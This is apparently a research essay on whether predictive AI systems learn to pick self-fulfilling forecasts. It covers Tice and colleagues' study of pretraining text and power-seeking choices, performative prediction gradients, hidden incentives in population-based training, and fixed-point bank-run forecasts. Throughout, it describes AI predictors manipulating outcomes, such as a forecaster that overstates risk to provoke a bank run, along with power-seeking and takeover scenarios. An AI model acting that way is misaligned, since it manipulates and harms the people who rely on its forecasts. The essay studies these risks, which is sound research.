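All of these systems end up making self-fulfilling predictions, though none of them needs to have that as a goal. The system that revises its story only searches for a consistent forecast. In the bank example, this also helps the depositors, because 4 per cent is the only figure that stays accurate after they read it. The danger comes when several forecasts would be accurate and something steers the choice between them. Revising the story also requires a program that goes back over its own forecast. A transformer doesn't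 do this while computing a single token, but a model that reasons at length in text can.

### The metal box

Maxwell awarded the prize to a commenter, Bunthut. In Bunthut's example, the predictor has a rough belief that a metal box on your desk will make whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The box is in fact the predictor. You ask it how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years.

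The right answer depends on how much effort you put into protecting the records, and your effort depends on what the box outputs, so the predictor has to predict the box's output. Suppose two answers would be self-fulfilling. If you get 90 per cent, you pay for good backups, and if you get 20 per cent, you neglect the disks and print everything. Printing uses more paper, and paper needs paperclips, so the kind of box the predictor assumes you have would output 20 per cent. The predictor therefore predicts that you will get 20 per cent and that your records will then have a 20 per cent chance of surviving, and it correctly answers 20 per cent.

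This machine behaves exactly as a paperclip maximiser would, because it predicts that the box will behave like one. It reports its honest estimate at every step, and no part of it values paperclips. Maxwell had argued that a predictor cannot use its own answer as a premise, since it would have to know the answer before working it out. Bunthut replied that a crude description of the box is enough, because "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple". The description becomes accurate because the predictor relies on it.

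In the follow-up, Maxwell suggested asking the box what would happen if everyone ignored its predictions, or if people took some particular action. Bunthut had already pointed out a problem with asking about actions, which is that the answer depends on the circumstances in which you would take the action, and you might take it mainly because the box had advised it. Bunthut thought a question would be safe if you were going to act at once, with no time to hear another forecast. Even that would not help if many people were acting on forecasts from their own boxes.

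The example does not explain where the belief about paperclips came from. A belief that the box maximises staples, or that it gives whatever answer most benefits its owner, would have confirmed itself just as well. A language model could get the belief from its training text, since so much of that text describes scheming machines.

Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument of this type, which they trace to a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. A system trained to imitate human writing starts treating its recent outputs as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It continues the story the way it predicts such stories would go, and the AI in the story takes over the world. They raise two objections. First, the system's training text came from people on Earth, so nothing in it favors the hypothesis that a superintelligence is writing, unless somebody deliberately sets up such a story. Second,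 a human author does not know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of that author will contain no workable plan.

Their second objection is strong against the conclusion they were attacking, human extinction, but much weaker against a manipulative forecast. Telling depositors that their bank is likely to fail takes no superhuman plan, and any novelist could think of it. Their first objection does not fit the way developers use these models. A chatbot usually starts from an instruction that identifies it as an AI assistant, so somebody does set up a text in which an AI is speaking, and the model has to fill in how an AI speaks and acts.

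### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested how much the filling-in depends on a model's training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they removed the 9.3 per cent of web text that their blocklist had flagged, plus 7.9 per cent of the later material, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. They trained two more models on the ordinary data with about 1 per cent of synthetic documents added. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. Other language models wrote them in forms such as research papers, news articles and science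 fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help an AI keep or gain power. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect would carry over. The models chose the harmful action at these rates.

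| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Since each scenario offers two actions, a model picking at random would choose the harmful one half the time. The rates of 45 and 51 per cent in the first column therefore indicate almost no overall preference, while 9 per cent indicates a clear preference for behaving well. Adding stories of badly behaved AI changed the rate by six points on familiar scenarios and not at all on the others. The good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over almost completely to the other scenarios.

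The drop from 45 to 31 per cent after filtering is the study's best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. Tice and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI in high-stakes situations, so it probably hadn't learned the considerations that make the harmful action attractive.

To see whether the differences would last, the researchers gave all four models the same additional training on conversations and on preferences between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI now chose it less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure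 to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. When they added documents about badly behaved AI only towards the end of the initial training, the increase in harmful choices persisted after the additional training.

Each initial training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which was too much for the researchers to repeat the runs from different random starting points. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, but the fall from 40 to 6 per cent on scenarios that the documents did not cover is hard to explain that way.

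The study supports one step of the metal-box argument, that a model's belief about how AI systems act can lead it to act the same way. Training rewarded these models for predicting documents in which an AI behaves well or badly. It did not reward them for behaving that way when somebody addressed them as an AI, yet the behaviour carried over.

The study does not show a model choosing predictions for their effects. Its scenarios state what each action would achieve, so the model never has to work out how its own answer will affect the world. The researchers' list of topics includes deception, flattery and power seeking, but not forecasting. Researchers could use the same design to test for the aim directly by adding documents in which prediction machines pick whichever forecast will make itself true, then asking the model for forecasts on matters that its answer could affect.

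### Why this aim and not another

Even if a network picks up an aim that nobody intended, a separate argument is needed to show that the aim is to make its predictions come true, and janus knew of no convincing one. Many different aims would produce the same output on every training document. A network might aim to be accurate by any available means, to work out what the writer of the text wrote next, or to achieve something unrelated that requires good predictions for now.

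Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, guessed at how such an aim could arise on the Bankless podcast in 2023. He said that a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to prefer tiny things that technically count as human, never appeared in its training data, and are "much easier to predict". He called this a very unreliable guess. Such a system would steer towards data that is easy to predict, and it would have a motive to change the world until its predictions were reliably right.

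The alignment researcher Quintin Pope replied that training a network on an objective almost never gives the network the goal of maximising that objective. "Predicting human text is something GPTs do, not something they want to do," he wrote. Water settles where its gravitational energy is lowest, but it does not dig lakebeds deeper to lower it further. The human visual system is under heavy pressure to predict what it will see next, yet people do not sit in dark rooms to make the task easier. Pope also reported, informally, that when a prompt tells a language model it can influence which texts go into its future training data, the model picks the texts that the character described in the prompt would pick, rather than simply the most predictable ones.

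After two readers commented, Pope conceded that he had overstated the point about people. The brain feeds some measures of its own activity into its reward system, and these may track how predictable the surroundings are. If unpredictable surroundings often come before something unpleasant, a person may also come to dislike them for their own sake. He still thought people rarely care much about the long-run accuracy of their vision.

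Pope's examples show that a system can predict very well without aiming to predict. They do not show that a network never acquires that aim, and water is a poor guide to what a network with billions of weights might represent. His observation about prompts is more relevant. It is evidence against the claim that a model always pursues predictable data, and it fits Tice and colleagues' finding that a model's behaviour depends on how it represents AIs. It is weaker evidence about what a network computes beneath the character it is playing.

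An aim unrelated to prediction might not survive training. Cohen and Hutter consider a network with one part that imitates people and another that has its own goal and would act on it when given the chance. During training, the second part only approves the first part's output, which a fixed "yes" would do equally well, so gradient descent would tend to repurpose its weights. They don't consider this argument conclusive, since it depends on the network's design, but it suggests that training may remove an unused aim rather than merely fail to reward it.

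The best reason to expect an aim of being accurate, rather than one of the other aims, is that it would help on every document. An argument Yudkowsky made in 2008 builds on this reason. He argued that a system needs to decide what to attend to and what to think about next in order to predict very well. It makes those decisions in pursuit of accuracy, and it could pursue accuracy better if it first gained control over the people it was predicting.

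Cohen and Hutter accept, for the sake of argument, that a predictor might contain a goal-directed part that decides where to direct attention. In their argument, this part could learn that its decisions affect the rest of the computation and that nothing matters after the prediction comes out. Or it could learn that its decisions affect a computer on Earth, and through it everything else. Both accounts fit all its experience, since its decisions have never had a visible effect on the outside world while it was computing. Cohen and Hutter expect it to learn the first account because that one is simpler.

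One objection is that a good predictor of human behaviour already has a detailed model of the Earth, including its computers, and so would have the second account without learning anything more. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a model includes what the system actually does but not what would happen if it did something else. To compare possible actions, the system would also need rules for inserting each one into its model of the world, and nothing in training leads it to learn those rules.

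Hubinger argues from simplicity, as do Cohen and Hutter, but they reach opposite conclusions because they count different sources of complexity. Hubinger counts the complexity added by storing the prediction machinery twice, while Cohen and Hutter count the complexity added by connecting the system's choices to the outside world. Neither side measured either quantity in a trained network, so simplicity can't yet settle the question.

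Cohen and Hutter's argument works best for the kind of prediction they had in mind, where the correct answer exists before the system responds, so later events cannot affect the response's accuracy. In the bank example, later events can affect accuracy, because the forecast is not right or wrong until the end of the month, after depositors have acted on it. If a network had learned to aim for accuracy in general, a question like this would give it a reason to consider what happens after it answers. Training on fixed text would neither have prepared it to do this nor taught it to ignore the opportunity.

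A good language model will need the ability to reason about such effects, but that ability is different from the aim. Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate people planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine must be given a goal and a set of possible actions, and that it returns only a plan, which someone or something still has to carry out. A model can therefore work out how a forecast in a newspaper story will move the market without applying the same reasoning to its own answer.

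A more ordinary way for a model to come to have this aim is by imitating people who choose forecasts for their effects, such as Maxwell's stock analyst. A model asked to write the analyst's column would imitate him best by looking, as he does, for a forecast that will still hold after it is published. Training on fixed text would have made the model good at this without rewarding any effect on the market, and the aim would last for as long as the model was writing as the analyst. Cohen and Hutter think imitators are safe from the worst outcomes because a good imitation of a person will not do what no person has ever done, but this does not rule out an aim that some people already have.

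## The case that selection begins when predictions affect the data

A model that imitates the stock analyst picks up his aim from the text it was given. Training could also reward such an aim directly if the events used to score a prediction happen after it and depend on it. Lukas Finnveden put this case to Maxwell in the discussion of the $100 prize.

### Scoring a forecast on what follows it

Maxwell expected a prediction machine to treat itself like any other object in the world, but Finnveden saw no reason why training should produce such a machine. Training selects against a machine whose forecasts turn out wrong, because it scores badly. If training happened to produce a machine that could reason correctly about the effects of its own forecasts and find a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true once it has had its effects, training would select for that machine.

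Maxwell answered that this works only if the training data include the results of the machine's own forecasts. Even then, he doubted that the machine could make much use of those results, since it has no access to a forecast before making it.

Finnveden backed his claim about online training with a thought experiment in which an algorithm randomly changes a model after every forecast, making larger changes when the forecast was more wrong. The model keeps changing while its forecasts fail and stays nearly the same while they succeed, regardless of why they succeed. Finnveden was fairly confident that, after enough training, the model would search for fixed points. He was more cautious about gradient descent, which computes each update as if the model's forecast had no effect on the data.

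Maxwell thought this sounded like reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. Finnveden largely agreed, but thought developers might not notice which kind of training they were doing. They could have a model forecast events, wait for the outcomes, compute the loss, and believe they were training on known answers as usual. But if the forecasts change events, a question no longer has exactly one correct answer, and the model's output works more like an action.

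The later field of performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict, supports him on this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes its basic problem as a special case of the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. Releasing a model is the action, and the model's loss on the data that follow its release serves as the reward. In this special case, the world responds to each model as if nobody had released one before.

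### The part of the gradient that ordinary training omits

Finnveden's caution about gradient descent has an exact mathematical form, which Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, worked out. Let θ be the model's weights, z a possible piece of data, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on it. Let p(z; θ) be the probability that z turns up when a model with those weights is in use. The expected loss L(θ) is the sum of p(z; θ) × ℓ(z; θ) over all possible z. The weights appear in both factors, so the gradient of the loss has two terms:

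∇L(θ) = Σ p(z; θ) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ)

The sum containing ∇ℓ, the fitting term, measures how the loss would change if the weights changed and the data stayed the same. The sum containing ∇p, the influence term, measures how the loss would change because different weights lead to different data. For text finished before training, p does not depend on the weights, so the influence term is zero.

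If developers run ordinary gradient descent on data collected after a model's release, the influence term is no longer zero, but the update still omits it. The update averages ∇ℓ over the collected data, which estimates only the fitting term.

Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 2 per cent plus half the figure the forecaster announces. The fitting term pulls the announcement towards the observed failure rate and is zero at 4 per cent, where the forecast is accurate. The influence term is half the difference between the forecaster's loss when the bank fails and its loss when the bank survives, because each extra point in the announcement moves half a point of probability from survival to failure. At an announcement of 4 per cent those losses are 3.22 and 0.04 nats, so announcing less would lower the expected loss. The two terms cancel at about 0.67 per cent, where the bank fails 2.3 per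 cent of the time and the expected loss is 0.123 nats, compared with 0.168 at the accurate forecast.

A search that kept whatever lowered the measured loss would thus end with a forecaster that announces less than a third of the real risk. The low forecast calms depositors, which keeps the bank open, and a bank that stays open is easy to predict. Honest probabilities minimise expected log loss only while the outcome is independent of the forecast. This complicates Finnveden's claim, because the forecasts that score best need not be the ones that come true. Selection through the influence term favours any effect on the world that lowers the loss, not just effects that fulfil a prediction.

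Izzo and colleagues show the effect of this omission in a simpler example. The model has one parameter, θ. Its loss is θ times a random number whose average is a₁θ + a₀, with both constants positive, so the parameter shifts the data. The expected loss is a₁θ² + a₀θ, which is lowest at θ = −a₀/(2a₁). Gradient descent on the observed data, if it settles at all, settles at −a₀/a₁, which is twice as far from zero. The expected loss there is 0, the same as at θ = 0.

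### How far the fitting term goes by itself

Ordinary gradient descent can still produce a forecaster that allows for its own influence. Suppose a network publishes failure forecasts for many banks, each of which would have a 2 per cent risk of failing if no forecasts were published. Each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to the risk at some banks and 0.8 of a point at others, where depositors are more nervous. A network trained only on records from before forecasts were published would announce 2 per cent for every bank. If it goes on training on what happens after its own announcements, the fitting term moves its forecasts towards 4 per cent for the banks with calmer depositors and 10 per cent for the rest, the same figures that a forecaster deliberately looking for fixed points would choose.

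So Finnveden's conclusion holds for gradient descent in a limited form. Online training rewards a network for taking the effects of its forecasts into account, and Maxwell's objection that the machine's forecast is not available to it in advance does not rule this out. The network needs only a rule that links nervous depositors to more failures, and it may not represent the fact that its own announcements frighten them. But the fitting term does not favor a forecast that keeps banks open over one that closes them if both are accurate.

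### Training methods that include the influence term

Trial and error includes the influence term automatically. An evolutionary search runs several versions of a model, measures how well each one does, and copies the best, even if that version did well because it changed its data.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a prediction's effect on the data by calculation. A method called REINFORCE draws an action at random from the model's probabilities, observes the reward, and makes the action more probable in proportion to the reward. If the action is a published forecast, the reward already includes the forecast's effect on the depositors, so the calculation doesn't require a theory of how depositors behave. Izzo and colleagues use a REINFORCE-style calculation to estimate the influence term. Developers now train language models in this way on text the models have written.

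A program can also compute the influence term with calculus, if it has a formula for how each piece of data depends on the weights. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) expresses the term as the rate at which the loss changes with the data, multiplied by the rate at which the data change with the weights.

Developers who want the influence term but have no such formula must measure it. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima et al., 2026) uses the example of a seller setting prices. With sales held fixed, a higher margin always means more profit, so a seller who follows only the fitting term keeps raising prices and drives customers away. The paper proposes releasing slightly altered models and recording how the data change. In its basic form, this method takes two extra releases per parameter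 for every update, which is practical for a list of prices but not for a network with billions of parameters. Developers will therefore not bring the influence term into a language model's training this way, deliberately or by accident. It could still enter through trial and error, reinforcement learning, or gradients that pass through the data.

### Hidden incentives

In early experiments, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing only the learning method, with the same data and the same measure of success, would lead a learner to exploit its influence on its data. Their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own outputs. For example, a website that recommends articles might measure how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting its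 users better, or by changing who its users are and what they like until they become easy to predict.

They distinguish between an incentive being present, being revealed and being pursued, which people often conflate. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. The recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable users whenever some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. This incentive is hidden if the learning method never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's visitors, and revealed if it does. Even then, the learner may fail to pursue it, perhaps because it cannot work out which articles would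 drive people away.

They suspected that population-based training reveals such incentives. This method trains many learners side by side with gradient descent. After every few steps, a period called the interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, including their weights. It then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, which determines how large each update is. This combines evolutionary search with gradient descent, and engineers normally use it to find good settings.

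#### The two-target test

In one test, the learner has no input and repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, and the learner's loss is its squared error, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. Byrnes's plea for zeros involves the same kind of tradeoff.

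In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, a guess above 0.5 makes the next step easier. The researchers wanted learners not to exploit this, and learners trained by gradient descent alone did not. Each update moves the guess towards the numbers that have just appeared, which average zero, and does not depend on how the guess affects the next step. When the researchers added population-based training with large populations, the learners often ended up with guesses above 0.5. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner whose guess has moved above 0.5 by chance. That learner's error then falls, and the copying step spreads its guess to other learners.

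#### The prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays every round against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

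Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the learner with REINFORCE and counted only the current round's reward, so it was meant to be myopic. Defecting is therefore the desired behaviour in this test, and a learner that mostly cooperates has failed.

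The plain learners again almost never failed. Population-based training often led to failure, but only when the population was large enough and the intervals between rounds of copying were short. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. They did not change the rewards or set the learners to look further ahead.

Cooperation arises partly because the copying step evaluates learners over more than one round. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. But population-based training had produced some cooperation even with an interval of one round, which evaluation over several rounds can't explain.

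For that case, they point to a correlation between a learner's current move and its previous one. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one of them switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the rest earn 0, so the copying step overwrites one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. The original earns −0.5 because it had just defected itself, so the copying step overwrites it with the copy. The defectors keep replacing each other, and defection does not spread to the cooperators.

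The researchers then used Q-learning to isolate the correlation. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. They again counted only the current reward and used no outer layer. In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Whenever the average for defecting rises, the learner defects several times in a row. The repeats earn −0.5, which brings the average back down to about the level for cooperating.

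The Q-learning result is more fragile than the three runs out of five suggest. In a larger set of experiments, the learner failed in 10 runs out of 30. To get even that many failures, the researchers had to give it an invented memory of defecting twice for a reward of −0.5 and start the game as though it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The failures that did occur lasted through runs of 50,000 rounds.

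#### Context swapping

The researchers also proposed a remedy called context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner replaces it, while its own next round depends on what another learner just did. If there are more learners than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy it has already used before the copying step compares the learners, so any sacrifice it made will have helped a competitor.

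This reduced the failures to nearly the level of plain learners in both tests, and eliminated them in the Q-learning runs. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

#### The news simulation

To see whether the same thing would happen in a setting closer to real use, Krueger and colleagues built a crude simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site shows that article at the top. The user's type then becomes more or less common on the site, depending on how much such users like the article. Their interest in the article's topic also grows a little each time, to reflect the fact that people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Recommendations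 therefore always change the audience in this simulation, and the researchers tested whether the learning method makes them change it more.

The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 networks, with and without the copying step. Copying made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster. The interests changed more in total, too. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of user.

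More accurate recommendations would change the audience faster with or without the copying step, so the researchers compared equally accurate networks. The copying step was associated with less audience change than plain training below 60 per cent accuracy, and with more change above it. They suggest that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive. The pattern held in other settings only if the audience began roughly evenly mixed and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

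Context swapping did not help here. It had no significant effect on how much the audience changed when the researchers combined it with the copying step, and without that step it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the site become less alike over time, so swapping moves a network that has adapted to one audience to another audience where different articles are popular. This is the more worrying of the results about the remedy because real audiences differ at least as much as simulated ones.

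The demonstrations are small, and nobody seems to have published a replication since. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma has a single parameter. In both tests, the researchers deliberately built the bargain into the environment and made it easy to find, because a learner that ignores an incentive in a complicated environment may have been too weak to find it. None of the learners had to represent the bargain, because the copying step needed only a learner that happened to make it.

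A language model trained on fixed text has no influence over its data, so applying population-based training to it would reveal nothing about this kind of selection. A closer parallel occurs after release, when developers try out several versions of a chatbot, measure how users respond, and keep the version that does best. Keeping the best version is like the copying step in population-based training, and a version could win by making its users easier to please. But developers compare few versions at long intervals, and in Krueger and colleagues' tests population-based training needed large populations and short intervals to produce the effect. Their results are better evidence that such selection can occur unnoticed than that it is strong in current practice.

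### When a network computes its own target

The influence can also occur inside a network, without passing through users or markets, when the same weights compute both a prediction and its target.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained such a network on photographs without labels. The program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently. An encoder turns each version into a list of numbers, and a small additional network called the predictor is trained to match one list to the other. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The network could reach this minimum without learning anything by encoding every photograph identically, which researchers call representation collapse.

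Chen and He normally prevented this collapse with a stop-gradient, which tells the program to treat the target as a constant when it computes the update. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to −1, its lowest possible value, and the network gave every image the same encoding. A classifier built on these encodings identified 0.1 per cent of test images correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories, compared with 67.7 per cent for the version with the stop-gradient.

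Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* that a stop-gradient removes the influence term from the update but leaves the loss unchanged, so the updates no longer follow the steepest way down. In Krueger and colleagues' vocabulary, the incentive to make the target easy is still present, but the learning method hides it. Whether it stays hidden also depends on other parts of the design. When Chen and He kept the stop-gradient but removed the predictor, the network still collapsed. Their loss treats the two versions of the photograph symmetrically, and without a predictor the remaining updates add up to the same direction as they would without the stop-gradient.

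Yao and colleagues also studied when training favors collapse. They trained networks to match images with category labels and to learn how to encode those labels. On handwritten digits and on small photographs, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, while the loss continued to fall. In their simplified mathematical model, this happens only if some examples cannot be classified consistently. When every example fits its category, the network can eliminate its error by predicting accurately, so changing the label encodings would not reduce the loss further. Similarly, a model that could influence the text it predicts would reduce its loss by doing so only to the extent that the text is otherwise unpredictable.

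#### Networks that predict themselves

Collapse is the extreme case, in which nothing constrains the target. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues studied a milder case in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024). They trained networks both to classify images or film reviews and to predict the activations of some of their own neurons. The loss was the usual classification loss plus a weighted squared difference between the predicted and actual activations. Both the prediction and the activations depend on the network's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce this difference by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict.

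The networks became simpler. In all three tasks, the weights in the final layer lay closer together than in networks trained without self-prediction. A theoretical measure of complexity, roughly the number of independent dimensions a network uses, also fell, and usually fell further when self-prediction counted for more. Accuracy on the main task usually changed little, though it improved slightly on the film reviews. In the smallest image networks, a heavy emphasis on self-prediction ruined classification.

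Premakumar and colleagues conclude that a network that learns to model itself also learns to be easy to model. Finnveden predicted this pattern, in which training changes the thing being predicted to suit the predictor, but here it occurs inside the network. The self-modeling experiment does not fully isolate this effect, because an extra task can also simplify a network by competing for its capacity. Premakumar and colleagues report no comparison in which a stop-gradient kept the activations from adapting, which would show how much of the simplification came from training the activations to be easier to predict.

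The later paper *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites the result and instead trains networks to predict how their own function changes after an intervention on their internal structure. Cohen and Hutter had argued that nothing in ordinary training teaches a predictor what would happen if it did something else. This method supplies roughly that kind of experience, but it doesn't teach networks how their answers affect readers.

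#### Language models with internal targets

Ordinary next-token prediction is safe from collapse because the target is a word in a document, which the model's weights can't change. Some researchers now add a target that the network computes itself. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains transformers to predict both the next token and their own next hidden state, the internal summary that the model will use to make its following prediction. This is meant to make the summary compact and complete.

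The paper tests removing the stop-gradient on the hidden state. On a collection of simple children's stories, the losses for the internal prediction improved slightly, by about 0.02, but the hidden states became no better at predicting the text. On an arithmetic puzzle and a path-finding puzzle, the stop-gradient was essential for high accuracy. So a language model, too, can score better by making its target easier to predict, even when next-token prediction on real text partly constrains that target. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which borrows the method, keeps the stop-gradient "to prevent representational collapse". The steering in these models affects only hidden states, so it would give a model no practice in choosing words for their effect on anyone.

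Developers can also let a model write its own training targets. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that train language models on their own labels to make their answers more consistent. A score for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs. The evidence suggests that this was not due to selection, in which the labelling methods would tend to pick the more harmful of several candidate answers to the same prompt. Instead, the labels as a whole differed from what the model would normally write, and training moved the model towards them. No gradient runs back through labels that are already written, so these models changed their own training targets without any reward for doing so.

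## Which prediction is chosen when several would come true

Each bank in the earlier examples had only one forecast that would still be accurate after depositors read it. A bank with more excitable depositors can have several, such as a low figure that keeps them calm and a high one that starts a run. The way a predictor arrives at its answer then determines which one it announces.

### When an accurate public forecast exists

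Let p be the announced probability that a bank will fail, and f(p) the probability that it fails once people have read the announcement. For the bank whose risk was 2 per cent plus half the announced figure, f(p) = 0.02 + 0.5p. A fixed point is a value of p for which f(p) = p, and this function has only one, at p = 0.04.

If f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the risk jump, then f has at least one fixed point. An announcement of 0 cannot be above the resulting risk, and an announcement of 100 per cent cannot be below it, so somewhere from 0 to 100 per cent the announcement must equal the resulting risk. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts with more than two outcomes.

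The guarantee fails if people's reactions change abruptly. Suppose a central bank rescues any bank whose announced risk of failure is 50 per cent or more, and that the actual risk is 5 per cent with a rescue and 80 per cent without one. Every announcement below 50 per cent then leads to a risk of 80 per cent, and every other announcement leads to a risk of 5 per cent, so no figure the forecaster could publish would be right.

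Economists worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes two papers from 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Simon. Merton's essay had raised the worry that social scientists could never publish a correct prediction, because the public would react to it. Simon considered election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity whose suppliers read price forecasts. Both papers used Brouwer's theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists if the quantities are bounded and the reactions are continuous.

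But the forecaster has to know how people will react to find that forecast, including how much they will believe it. Palacio-Vera points out that the correct forecast is different for each degree of belief, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster ever discovers. He also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam.

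The distinction helps show when there will be several fixed points. If everyone is a hermit, a higher forecast leads to a lower result, so f slopes downwards and can equal p only once. Trackers make f slope upwards, but Banach's fixed-point theorem still guarantees a single fixed point if each extra point in the forecast adds less than some fixed fraction of a point to the risk. A bank can have several fixed points only if, over some range, an extra point in the forecast adds at least a full point to the risk.

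### A bank with three fixed points

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The probability of a run after the announcement is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so those are the fixed points. Between these points, the resulting risk differs from the announced one. Announcing a risk of 50 per cent leads to a risk of 47.6 per cent, and announcing 70 per cent leads to 71.8 per cent.

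Suppose the newspaper covers many such banks and retrains its AI after every round, so that each new announcement equals the failure rate that followed the last one. If the first announcement is 50 per cent, the next three are 47.6, 44.6 and 41.0. The figure falls to 11.6 by the tenth round and continues towards 10. If the first announcement is 70 per cent, the figure climbs towards 90.

The slope of f explains why the announcements settle at 10 or 90 per cent and not at 60. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the distance from it by the slope. The slope is 0.4 at 10 per cent and 0.64 at 90 per cent, so the distance shrinks. At 60 per cent the slope is 1.225, so a small distance grows by more than a fifth each round. A newspaper that starts below 60 per cent therefore ends up with calm depositors and one that starts above it ends up with runs, although nothing in the retraining compares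 the two results.

The expected log loss is the same at 10 per cent and 90 per cent, 0.325 nats, because the forecaster is equally uncertain in both cases. At 60 per cent it is 0.673 nats. The expected score of an accurate forecast depends only on the forecast itself, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point lying between others never scores best under a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, reporting the true probabilities has a better expected score than any other report.

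### What a score-maximising predictor announces

A predictor that accounts for its own influence need not report a fixed point. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when its effect on the outcome is included. It is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the outcomes it causes, with those outcomes held fixed. For probability forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general neither property implies the other.

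The formula for the newspaper's bank gives these results:

| Announced risk | Resulting risk | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.252 |

The last forecast is the performatively optimal one. A predictor that maximised its expected log score would predict a run and overstate the risk by nearly four points.

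The predictor would favour the run because the run is easier to predict. A forecast of certain failure raises the risk to 94.6 per cent, while even the most reassuring forecast leaves it at about 8 per cent, so frightening depositors removes more uncertainty than calming them. The predictor overstates the risk because each extra point in the announcement makes the run a little more certain, and up to 97.3 per cent this gain outweighs the penalty for inaccuracy. Under the quadratic score, a common alternative based on squared errors, the best-scoring announcement would be 100 per cent.

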